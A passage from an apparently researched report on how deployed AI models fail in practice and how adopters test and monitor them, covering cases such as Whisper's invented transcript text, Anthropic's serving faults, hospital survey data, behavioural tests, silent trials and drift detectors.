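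The system often gave no result because it rejected any photograph below a set quality. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that lighting differed between clinics and that some images had blurs or dark areas. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

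Under the original protocol, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. When planning their test, Raumviboonsuk and colleagues assumed that about 6% of people with diabetes had sight-threatening disease. If 200 of 1,000 patients had rejected images and the same rate applied to them, 188 would have made the trip without having the disease. The true number might be lower, because eyes that are hard to photograph may be less healthy.

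Rejecting a poor image can be correct. In the archive test, specialists reviewed a sample of images where the system and the local grader disagreed about whether they could be graded, and agreed with the system 71.5% of the time. The harm came from combining a cautious threshold with rooms where good images were hard to take and automatic referral after a rejection. Nurses who believed a rejected image showed no disease sometimes spent time retaking or editing it.

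Slow connections added to the delays, because the system had to upload every image for processing. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, each upload took 60 to 90 seconds. One nurse told the researchers that the clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

The first fix left the model unchanged. Eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. Google also started design workshops with nurses and camera operators at future sites. Okolo (2020) argues in *AI in the "Real World"* that this kind of work would have done more good before installation, because nurses and patients already knew much of what the researchers learned.

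The system's accuracy held up in live use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covers 7,651 patients in the Thai programme, reports 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening disease. Of these patients, 31.5% received a referral for eye disease, poor vision or an ungradable image, so a clinic has to consider the number of referrals as well as the accuracy.

### Invented text in Whisper's transcripts

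Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022, with tests in which it was more accurate than competing services. The usual measure for such tests is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

This measure rises only slightly when a model occasionally invents text. If Whisper adds a made-up sentence of ten words to one recording in 100, and the recordings average 14 words, the error rate rises by 10 / 1,400, or 0.7 percentage points. Ten harmless one-word errors would raise it by the same amount. The formula can't be used on a recording with no speech, because it would divide by zero.

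In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked directly for invented text. They used 13,140 short recordings of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They sent every recording to OpenAI's hosted Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May. The text Whisper invents often changes from one run to the next. After one speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, the first transcript added a mixing bowl of softened butter, while the second added dipping sticks in egg wash.

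A program picked out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses text invented identically in both runs. The two runs produced 312 affected transcripts, and 38% of them contained something harmful, such as violence, a false statement about someone's health or a made-up name.

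Long pauses seem to be part of the cause. Invented text occurred in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, which averaged 41% non-speech, and in 1.2% of the control group's recordings, which averaged 15%. In Koenecke and colleagues' statistical model, a rise from 15% to 41% corresponds to about 28% higher odds of invented text. This effect is modest, and it comes from observational data rather than an experiment that varied the pauses.

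Services from five other companies invented no text on the 187 recordings. The researchers had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favours the other services, which might fail on different recordings.

When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Chance cannot explain the improvement, because most of the recordings had failed in both earlier runs. Those runs produced 312 affected transcripts from the 187 recordings, so 125 recordings must have failed twice. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the improvement to updates made to Whisper in late November, about 14 months after its release.

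Adopters also found the problem. In an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2024), more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described made-up passages in Whisper's transcripts. By then, hospitals were using Whisper-based tools to transcribe doctors' conversations with patients. An invented drug or symptom could therefore enter a medical record, and a doctor reading the note weeks later may not be able to recognise it as false. Keeping the recording allows someone to check the note against it.

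Later versions of Whisper still invent text when nobody is speaking. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tests how the type and length of a sound affect how often this happens. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that, in that study, the large-v3 version invented text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same version on their own test set. The two rates depend on which sounds the researchers chose, and neither is comparable with the 1.4% for interviews, because nearly every interview recording contained speech.

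One repair, by Aparin and colleagues, adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs. It cut the rate of invented text in their tests from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% with no loss. The 2025 investigation proposes a simpler repair, which is to filter out the phrases Whisper most often invents. The filter would have to keep a phrase such as "thank you" when someone actually said it.

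The fault can also spread to other models. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on transcripts that Whisper had written. But the fault doesn't necessarily carry over. *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less text than the original Whisper on long recordings.

### Three serving faults behind Claude

The fourth case serves as a comparison, because the same company developed and operated the models. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for equivalent results on all three. In August and early September 2025, users complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the serving system that overlapped in time.

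The first was a routing error. From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. After one request went to a wrong server, the same user's next request was likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

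A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the second fault. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, and a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The third fault appeared after a change to the code that finds the most probable next tokens. The change exposed an error in the compiler, which translates the code for the TPU, and the system sometimes dropped the most probable token. The error depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

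Anthropic corrected the routing, undid the other two changes and switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the routing fault from August 5 to September 4. In the log, Anthropic also thanked users whose detailed reports helped it isolate the faults.

Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often still gets the answer right after an isolated mistake. The results were also noisy, and the three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, which looked like random inconsistency. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they had trouble collecting examples of bad answers.

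A small routing error would barely change a test score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of the questions on a 1,000-question test correctly, but only 40% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the score falls by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error of about 2.5 points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 6.4 points, which the test could detect, but only if its questions passed through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will use more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

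### Comparing the routes of discovery

In each case, a measure that people already trusted had given no sign of the failure.

| Case | Reassuring measure | What exposed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Nearly all requests finished | The same requests sent to the developer's service |
| Thai clinics | High accuracy on gradable archive images | Researchers watching nurses at work |
| Whisper | Low word error rate | Two transcripts of each recording, checked against a human one |
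| Claude | The developer's routine evaluations | Complaints from users |

Comparing an installation with a reference is the most precise of these methods. It gave the vLLM engineer a number to match and a way to test each suspected cause. But it requires a working reference, and it can't reveal a fault that both systems share. Running Whisper twice requires no second system, but it finds only errors that change between runs.

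Watching people at work takes months, but it can reveal problems nobody had thought to measure, such as the time a nurse spends editing a rejected photograph. User complaints cover far more situations than any test, but they depend on users recognising a bad answer. That is easy when an English reply contains Thai characters and hard when a transcript contains a plausible but wrong sentence. Complaints about Claude also reached a company that could inspect the whole serving system, which a team using someone else's endpoint cannot do.

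The evidence for a cause is also stronger in some cases than in others. Correcting Kimi K2's prompts restored most of the missing tool calls without any change to the weights, which is close to a controlled experiment. The explanation for why Whisper invents text rests mainly on correlations with pauses.

### What four cases leave out

Case reports don't show how common a failure is. The vLLM post shows that one installation lost most of its tool calls, but not how many others had the same fault or how many worked from the start. Koenecke and colleagues give a rate, but only for one set of interviews and one service in 2023. Systematic audits of hosted endpoints, such as the one that flagged 11 of 31 in 2024, come closer to measuring how common a problem is.

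Published cases also over-represent failures that someone noticed, understood and was free to describe. All four cases here concern well-known models, and the investigators had engineering skills, research funding or access to the developer. Okolo observes that people tend to hear only about successes or about projects at large, well-funded institutions. A small clinic that abandons a disappointing system may never learn why it performed poorly, and others will hear about the clinic's experience only if an incident reporting system collects it.

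## Interviews, surveys and software records

Case reports describe single failures in detail. To learn what adopters usually do, researchers have interviewed model users, surveyed hospitals, and read forums, bug reports, software releases and scientific papers.

### Forms of reuse in scientific papers

Scientists usually modify the models they reuse. Synovic and colleagues searched four groups of open-access journals (BMJ, F1000, Frontiers and PLOS) and found 1,833 natural science papers that reused a pretrained model. Of these, 1,329 (73%) adapted a model to a new task, 318 (17%) deployed an existing model in a new environment, and 50 (3%) reimplemented a published design. For most of these papers, the developer's published score therefore applies only to the model before it was adapted.

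Reuse was most common in biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology, with 888 papers, followed by neuroscience with 416 and agricultural and biological sciences with 357. A paper can count towards more than one field. In 1,123 papers, scientists ran the model on experimental data to get results. Synovic and colleagues call this the "test" stage, but the term doesn't mean that the scientists tested the model. An unnoticed error at this stage could go straight into a paper's findings.

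These counts are approximate because a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, classified the papers. The researchers adjusted its instructions until it agreed with their own reading in 18 of 20 checked answers, so it may agree with them less often on other papers. At least 136 of the 1,833 papers have none of the three labels.

### How experienced users choose a model

Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for 30 to 45 minutes each. They had contacted 100 of the site's top model uploaders, and the participants had contributed between 4 and 2,500 models each. Eleven worked with language models, and all 12 described their deep learning skills as intermediate or expert. A clinic or small company without such staff may choose and test models less carefully than these users do.

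Most interviewees took a model from the hub and fine-tuned it. Some downloaded several candidates, fine-tuned each one and compared them on their own task, which is close to the practice that the experiments on distribution shift support. Nearly all the interviewees considered popularity when deciding which models to try. One said popularity usually goes along with good maintenance and can indicate quality. But download counts also include people who tried a model and gave up on it.

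Ten interviewees complained of missing information, such as details of the training data, the licence or the model's robustness. Nine had found that a model's accuracy or speed differed from what its developer claimed. Two of them sometimes could not reproduce the claimed results even with the developer's steps, data and hardware configuration. The interviews can't show whether the claims or the installations were at fault, though Montes and colleagues found measurable gaps between model collections.

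Three interviewees mentioned security or privacy. One was unwilling to send sensitive data to a hosted endpoint, and another worried that someone could upload a model trained with malicious intent. Jiang and colleagues checked model repositories for digital signatures, which let users confirm who changed a model's files. Only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.2%) had any signed changes.

The researchers stopped recruiting because no new themes had appeared after the seventh interview. They had probably heard most of what this group would bring up, but the counts don't measure how common each problem is. The sample was not random, and even in a random sample, nine out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

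### Questions, bugs and issue reports

Forums include less experienced users. *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues, 2024) analysed 455 topics sampled from 11,175 posted on Hugging Face's forums between 2020 and 2023. The largest group of problems, at 14%, concerned using and understanding models. Training made up 12%, and memory and performance 11%. Another 7% involved outputs that users could not understand.

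Taraghi and colleagues also looked for the causes of 72 problems where the person asking had accepted an answer. They attributed 42 to gaps in the user's knowledge and 24 to missing features, poor documentation or bugs at Hugging Face. These 72 problems may overrepresent knowledge gaps, because about 84% of the sampled topics had no accepted answer, and a question that a link to the manual can answer is easier to resolve than one about a model that gives wrong results.

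*An Empirical Study on the Bugs Found while Reusing Pre-trained Natural Language Processing Models* (Pan, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) covers 11 popular language models. The researchers identified 984 bugs from 9,214 issues, which are the reports and requests that people post on a project's GitHub page. About 32% were initialization bugs, such as a wrong setting or too little memory to load the model. The share was 3.5% in an earlier collection of bugs from other deep learning software, where developers mostly build their own models. Two thirds of the initialization bugs made the program stop, so users could hardly miss them.

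Another bug produced wrong output without a crash. A developer had fine-tuned a multilingual model to translate Spanish into English. It worked on long sentences but translated short ones into Arabic. A test set of mostly long sentences could have missed this, although anyone who saw an Arabic answer would have noticed the error.

Both collections come from places where people discuss the models themselves. In *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) looked instead at finished software that uses pretrained models, such as image editors and a tool for labelling medical concepts in text. They read 8,373 issues from 31 projects and found 840 related to pretrained models. They sorted the 915 separate problems or requests in these issues into seven categories.

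| Category | Number | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model | 178 | Input data in the wrong shape or format |
| Performance and output quality | 172 | Blank or distorted images |
| Software environment | 118 | Two libraries that need incompatible versions |
| Information and documentation | 115 | Outdated instructions |
| Hardware | 115 | Not enough memory |
| Model files and configuration | 111 | A missing weights file |
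| Requests for new functions | 106 | Support for another model |

Poor output was the most common type of problem, with 106 cases, so users report bad results as well as crashes. Many of these cases came from image and video tools, where users can see at once that the output is blank or distorted. One project supplied 239 of the 840 issues, so its users and subject matter could noticeably affect the totals.

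People can only report failures they notice, which distorts all such counts. Suppose a model causes 100 crashes and gives 100 plausible but wrong answers, and users report half of the crashes but only 5% of the wrong answers. The project would receive 50 reports of crashes and five of wrong answers, so wrong answers would make up 9% of the reports but 50% of the failures. Pan and colleagues' method may add to this effect, because they searched for words such as "bug" and "error" and left out issues that the maintainers had marked as not worth fixing.

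### Time taken to resolve problems

Banyongrakkul and colleagues also compared 401 closed issues about pretrained models with 401 other closed issues from the same projects. The issues about models took an average of 40 days to close, compared with 26 for the others. The two groups had a similar mix of bugs, questions and requests, so the type of issue probably doesn't explain the gap.

The evidence for a real difference is fairly weak. The researchers tested only whether issues about models took longer, and got a p-value of 0.047. A two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction, would have given about 0.09, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A few very slow cases also affect the averages. One model issue stayed open for 1,260 days, which adds about three days to its group's average.

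The differences between categories of model problem are clearer (p < 0.001). Issues about performance and output quality took the longest, an average of 79 days. Within that category, problems with training and evaluation took 202 days, and requests to retrain or fine-tune a model for better accuracy took especially long. A project can often fix a missing file or a version conflict by editing its own code, but better accuracy may require new data and computing power, or a different model.

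### Adding models without removing old ones

Software projects change their pretrained models less often than their libraries, the packages of ordinary code they depend on. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, collected 4,988 releases from 323 open-source projects. They compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases, starting from when each project first used a pretrained model. At least one model changed in 14.4% of the pairs, and at least one library changed in 38.1%.

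Part of this gap exists because the researchers could not detect model updates, since models on Hugging Face rarely have version numbers. Updates to a new version made up about 39% of the library changes. Counting only additions gives a fairer comparison. Among projects that made any, a typical one added a model every 3.75 releases and a library every two.

Projects also seldom removed models. Of 1,426 model changes, 1,263 (89%) were additions, 119 were removals and 44 were replacements. Among library changes, 38% were additions and 23% were removals. Some model additions were new uses of a model the project already had, so they didn't all add a new model to maintain.

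The researchers followed 451 release lines, which are separate sequences of versions (a project may maintain more than one). Models changed in 217 of these lines, and 85 ended with more models than they had at first adoption, typically twice as many. Maintainers of the projects that gained models have more to retest whenever the data or the surrounding software changes. They also have little reason to look at an old model that still runs without errors.

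A project can also receive a different model without changing its own code. Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite research that found only 12% of projects specified the exact revision of a model to load. The others may get whatever files the developer has most recently uploaded. The new files can include a useful fix, as when Moonshot corrected Kimi K2's template, but the adopter's earlier tests may no longer apply.

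### Models added for testing

Some projects add a model mainly to test their software. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found a stated reason for 328 of the 1,426 model changes, usually in a commit message (a developer's note on a code change) or in the discussion of a proposed change. Developers made 120 of these changes to add new functions and 107, about a third, to address gaps in testing or evaluation. The researchers call this use of models for testing "Testing by Proxy" and interpret it as a response to uncertainty about how models will behave. They found no equivalent for libraries, since developers rarely add a second library just to check the first.

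A closer look at the 107 changes suggests a narrower explanation for most of them.

| Reason for the change | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| Test how the software prepares data for a model | 52 |
| Add a quick test that the software still works | 35 |
| Evaluate or benchmark a model | 14 |
| Deal with inconsistent or poor output | 4 |
| Remove a redundant test | 2 |

The first two reasons account for 87 of the 107 changes and mainly concern the code around the model. For example, one project added multilingual models to check that its software split text correctly in nine African languages. Such tests are useful because faults in preparing inputs can greatly reduce accuracy, as they did for Kimi K2. But these tests don't measure how often a model is right on the adopter's data.

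Projects also reduce the computation their tests need in ways that limit what the tests can detect. One project replaced a Whisper model in its tests with a tiny version that had random weights. The tests can still confirm that a recording goes in and text comes out, and they would probably catch a missing file or an incompatible library. They could not detect that the real model invents sentences, because a model with random weights produces only meaningless text.

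Developers have good reason to keep these tests small, since they may run them after every code change. They may also evaluate accuracy elsewhere without recording it in the project's public files. Because 77% of the model changes had no stated reason, the true share made for testing could be higher or lower than a third. The evidence suggests that many projects test more routinely whether a model runs than whether its answers are good, but it doesn't show how many never check the answers.

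The sample probably favours careful projects. Banyongrakkul and colleagues included only open-source projects, mostly written in Python, with regular and recent releases. Their program could also miss models named in a configuration file or chosen while the software runs. These records don't show whether companies that keep their code private test more or less thoroughly.

### Local testing in US hospitals

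Hospitals use finished models more often than they build their own. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. About 69% used predictive AI, and 74% of these had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. The sepsis re-tests show why these hospitals need results from their own patients.

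Nong and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 round of the same survey to estimate how many hospitals obtain such results. Among hospitals with predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. The other 39% may include hospitals that tested some of their models for accuracy. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, separates hospitals that tested most of their models from those that tested only some.

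| Hospitals with predictive AI that did this | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy for at least some models | 80% | 82% |
| Tested accuracy for all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Tested bias for at least some models | 73% | 74% |
| Tested bias for all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored at least some models after installation | Not asked | 79% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after installation | Not asked | 58% |

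Nong and colleagues' figures are close to the shares of hospitals that tested all or most models in 2023, so the figures probably leave out hospitals that tested only a few. Testing had become more thorough by 2024, but more than a quarter of hospitals still did not report testing most of their models for accuracy. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same percentages from the same surveys, which confirms the calculation but adds no independent evidence about hospitals.

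Many of the remaining hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models. In 2024, 15% gave this answer about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about evaluation or monitoring after installation. That leaves only about 3% to 5% that reported no such work. The survey usually goes to the chief information officer, but IT staff shared responsibility for evaluation at only 41% of hospitals, compared with 66% for a specific committee or task force. Some of the "don't know" answers may therefore come from hospitals where another department had tested the models. Even so, results the chief information officer doesn't know about may not reach the people who install and configure the model.

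Hospitals that depend most on outside models may also test least. Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common at hospitals that developed some of their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. A model built elsewhere generally needs a local test more than one trained on the hospital's own patients, but the survey doesn't show which models each hospital tested. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that testing was more common at hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risks than at those that used them for outpatient follow-up.

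These samples are much larger than those in the interviews, but only 58% of hospitals responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to respond. Huang's team and the government researchers both gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of hospital. This weighting cannot correct for a hospital's reasons for not answering, such as having no one who knows about its models.

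A "yes" in the survey is also little evidence of the test's quality. A hospital that had scored the sepsis model only by patient, not by prediction, could truthfully report that it had tested the model for accuracy, yet not know how many false alarms its nurses would receive. The survey would reveal much more if it asked each hospital for the date, number of patients and main result of its latest test of one named model.

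## Evidence on tests before adoption and monitoring afterwards

The US hospital surveys show how many hospitals test their models, but not whether those tests could have caught a failure. A test on 20 cases may expose a broken installation but will usually miss a five-point fall in accuracy. Researchers have measured how well several of these practices work, and some of the remaining questions can be answered with simple arithmetic.

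### Rerunning the developer's test

Rerunning a published test can expose an installation failure only if the adopter runs it on the software that will serve users. *AuditKIT* (2026) tests a set of Cohere models on one factual question in five languages, running each model in several ways. North Micro Vision Instruct answered three of the five correctly in Transformers and all five in vLLM. Two larger models answered all five correctly in both. Five answers are far too few to compare accuracy, and *AuditKIT* presents them only as a compatibility check.

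The rerun should also resemble the adopter's own use. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compares hosting routes, including the developer's official one. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, seven routes scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, and chance could explain the differences. On Terminal-Bench, which strains the infrastructure more by having a model complete long tasks at a command line, the model passed 48 of 89 tasks through the official route, while 47 of the 89 attempts through DigitalOcean's route timed out. An adopter who had tested that route only with short questions would have had no warning of the timeouts. *FailureAtlas* (2026) makes the broader point that ordinary benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how faithfully the infrastructure delivers its answers.

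### Labelled local cases

A matching score on the developer's test gives no information about local data, so the adopter also needs local cases with confirmed answers. Suppose a developer reports 90% accuracy, and the adopter wants to find out whether local accuracy is only 85%. The required number of randomly chosen cases is approximately

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²,

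where p₀ is 0.90 and p₁ is 0.85. Setting z_α to 1.645 gives a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Setting z_β to 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Then

n = (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357)² / 0.05² ≈ 252.

In 250 cases, the adopter would expect 25 errors at 90% accuracy and about 38 at 85%. The dividing line is about 33.

This is far fewer than the 740 cases that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a margin of five points, because the test checks only for a fall, allows a one-in-five chance of missing it, and accounts for error rates near 10% varying less between samples than rates near 50%. The number of cases needed depends heavily on the size of the fall. About 70 are enough to detect a fall to 80%, but a fall to 88% takes about 1,470.

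Testing accuracy in rare subgroups takes many more cases. Suppose one patient in 20 belongs to a group for which accuracy has dropped from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy falls only to 88%, and a test of 250 cases would miss that drop about two times in three. An adopter who looked separately at the 13 or so group members in the sample would probably notice the drop within the group. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% within the group would take 250 of its members, which means sampling about 5,000 patients at random. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, the sample would have to be 25,000.

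Staff can avoid most of this work if they can recognise group members in advance and label 250 of them. They can't do this for a rare disease, because nobody knows who has it before diagnosis. If sepsis occurs in 4.1% of visits, as it did at Michigan, a hospital would have to review about 6,100 visits to find 250 cases. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model is equally accurate for ten groups, ten separate tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of flagging at least one.

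A hospital can test a simple baseline on the same labelled cases with almost no extra work. Given Michigan's figures for the second sepsis model (60% sensitivity and 83% specificity), the model would classify about 82% of visits correctly, while a rule that never raises an alert would classify about 96% correctly. That rule is useless because it misses every case of sepsis, so accuracy is the wrong measure for this task. A better baseline is either what the hospital would otherwise use, such as an early warning score, or a small model built from vital signs, like the one that revealed the first sepsis model's dependence on doctors' orders.

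### Behavioural tests

A random local sample contains few examples of any particular difficulty. Behavioural tests add inputs designed to check one ability at a time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for building such tests for language models. The user lists abilities the task requires, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and writes up to three kinds of test for each.

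- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. A template such as "I didn't love the {thing}" can generate hundreds of them.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as a place name, and checks that the answer stays the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its predicted mood more positive.

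Invariance and directional tests don't require labels, because they compare a model's outputs with each other. Ribeiro and colleagues applied all three kinds of test to commercial services that classify text as positive or negative, and to research models trained on film reviews. The table shows how often each failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa (research model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
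| Negated criticism, such as "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% |
| Criticism withdrawn at the end of the sentence | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 7.2% |
| Changed place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Added negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |

A held-out test can hide such weaknesses. BERT, another research model, was 91.5% accurate on ordinary test sentences that contained a negation, but failed 84.8% of the tests in which the negation came at the end.

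These services date from 2019, so the failure rates describe old models, but the evidence about the method is less dated. The Microsoft team that ran one of the services already tested it extensively and received fault reports from many customers. In a session of about five hours using the method, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about.

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 language researchers and engineers two hours to test a model that recognises duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing. Those who received a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Most of the gain therefore came from a short list that is free to copy. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be due to chance.

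How much such a weakness lowers overall accuracy depends on how often users write that kind of sentence, as with typing errors in prompts. The tests also find only the faults that someone thinks to look for. All three commercial services passed simple checks with sentences such as "I am a black woman", but Ribeiro and colleagues caution that this does not prove the services fair.

### Silent running

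In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model processes new cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions do not see its output. This tests the model on local patients, equipment and data feeds without affecting anyone's care.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe such a trial of their own model in *The silent trial*. The model uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial from August to December 2020. It flagged every kidney as obstructed and therefore needing surgery.

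The main cause of the low AUROC was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, which lose some detail when compressed, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The team had also suspected differences between the patients. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Both differences were statistically significant, but giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

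The 0.85 may be an overestimate, because the team found the repair on the same data. The team then retrained the model on the old and new images together and tested it on fresh data in a second silent trial, where the AUROC was 0.91. An invariance test could have revealed the fault with less work. It would compare the model's predictions for the same raw images saved as PNG and as JPEG, which requires no diagnoses, although someone would have to think of trying it.

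The second trial also shows why performance in rare subgroups is hard to measure. Kwong and colleagues took a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup as support for the model's safety. But only six of the 75 observations of obstructed kidneys came from girls. A model that catches 60% of such cases would still catch all six about 5% of the time. The 75 observations came from only 28 patients, so even the overall sensitivity rests on less evidence than 75 independent cases would provide.

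Other hospitals have used silent runs to monitor a model over time or to adjust it. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports monthly results for 1,052 admissions to a children's hospital over six months. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British system whose operators used the silent run to choose its settings.

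A silent trial takes months, and it can't show how people will respond to the model or whether patients will benefit. In the Thai eye clinics, a silent trial would have shown how many photographs the system rejected, but not that nurses would spend time retaking them. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a step before randomised trials rather than a substitute for them.

### Alarms based on inputs

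Once a model is in use, its inputs are available immediately, but confirmed outcomes often arrive much later, so many monitors check whether recent inputs differ from older ones. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of detecting such differences in images.

1. Collect a reference sample and a recent sample, and run the model on both.
2. Keep the model's predicted probability for each class, which reduces an image to a few numbers.
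3. For each class, apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. It finds the largest gap between the shares of reference and recent cases that fall below any given value.
4. Raise an alarm if any gap is larger than chance would explain. The more classes there are, the stricter the threshold (the Bonferroni correction).

Suppose 40% of the reference probabilities and 55% of the recent ones are below 0.2, and this gap of 0.15 is the largest at any threshold. With 200 cases in each sample, chance produces a gap above 0.136 only 5% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm. With 100 cases in each, the limit is 0.192 and the monitor raises no alarm. It would also raise none with 200 cases and ten classes, because the correction for testing ten classes increases the limit to 0.173.

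In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, a method for detecting shifts caught 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones when given 100 recent images. With 10,000 images, it caught all of the large shifts and 54% of the small ones.

A monitor that runs every day has many chances to raise a false alarm, so its false alarm rate matters as well as its detection rate. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard income dataset. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm when there was no drift.

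| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 cases a day | 200 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 |
| Classifier trained to tell old cases from new | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The PSI, which is common in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins and calculates

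PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of reference and recent cases in bin i. Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. Without any drift, the average PSI is roughly 9/n for a batch of n cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. With 50 cases and 14 features, chance will push at least one feature over the threshold almost every day.

A detector that raises few alarms may be missing real changes. Maximum mean discrepancy, which works well for comparing endpoints' answers, almost never detected the change when Singh gradually altered people's ages. The KS test detected it on up to 90% of drift days. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms but made detection somewhat worse. However, the detailed false-alarm counts are the same with and without the correction, so the experiment doesn't establish the size of that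 trade-off.

How researchers count alarms also affects such comparisons. A detector may raise five alarms for one real change. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first alarm within a set time after a change as true, any further alarms in that period as repeats, and only alarms outside it as false.

Real monitoring can find much less than Singh's simulation did. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* covers six months at a laboratory that looks for traces of leukaemia in blood and bone marrow. Of 874 samples, 26 triggered an alert. Staff investigated these and found individual unusual samples but no general shift. Their rule for declaring a shift required at least five samples on one day to deviate in the same direction. The laboratory averaged about five samples a day, so on a typical day nearly every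 sample would have had to deviate. This rule can catch a badly adjusted instrument, but it would miss a change affecting a minority of patients.

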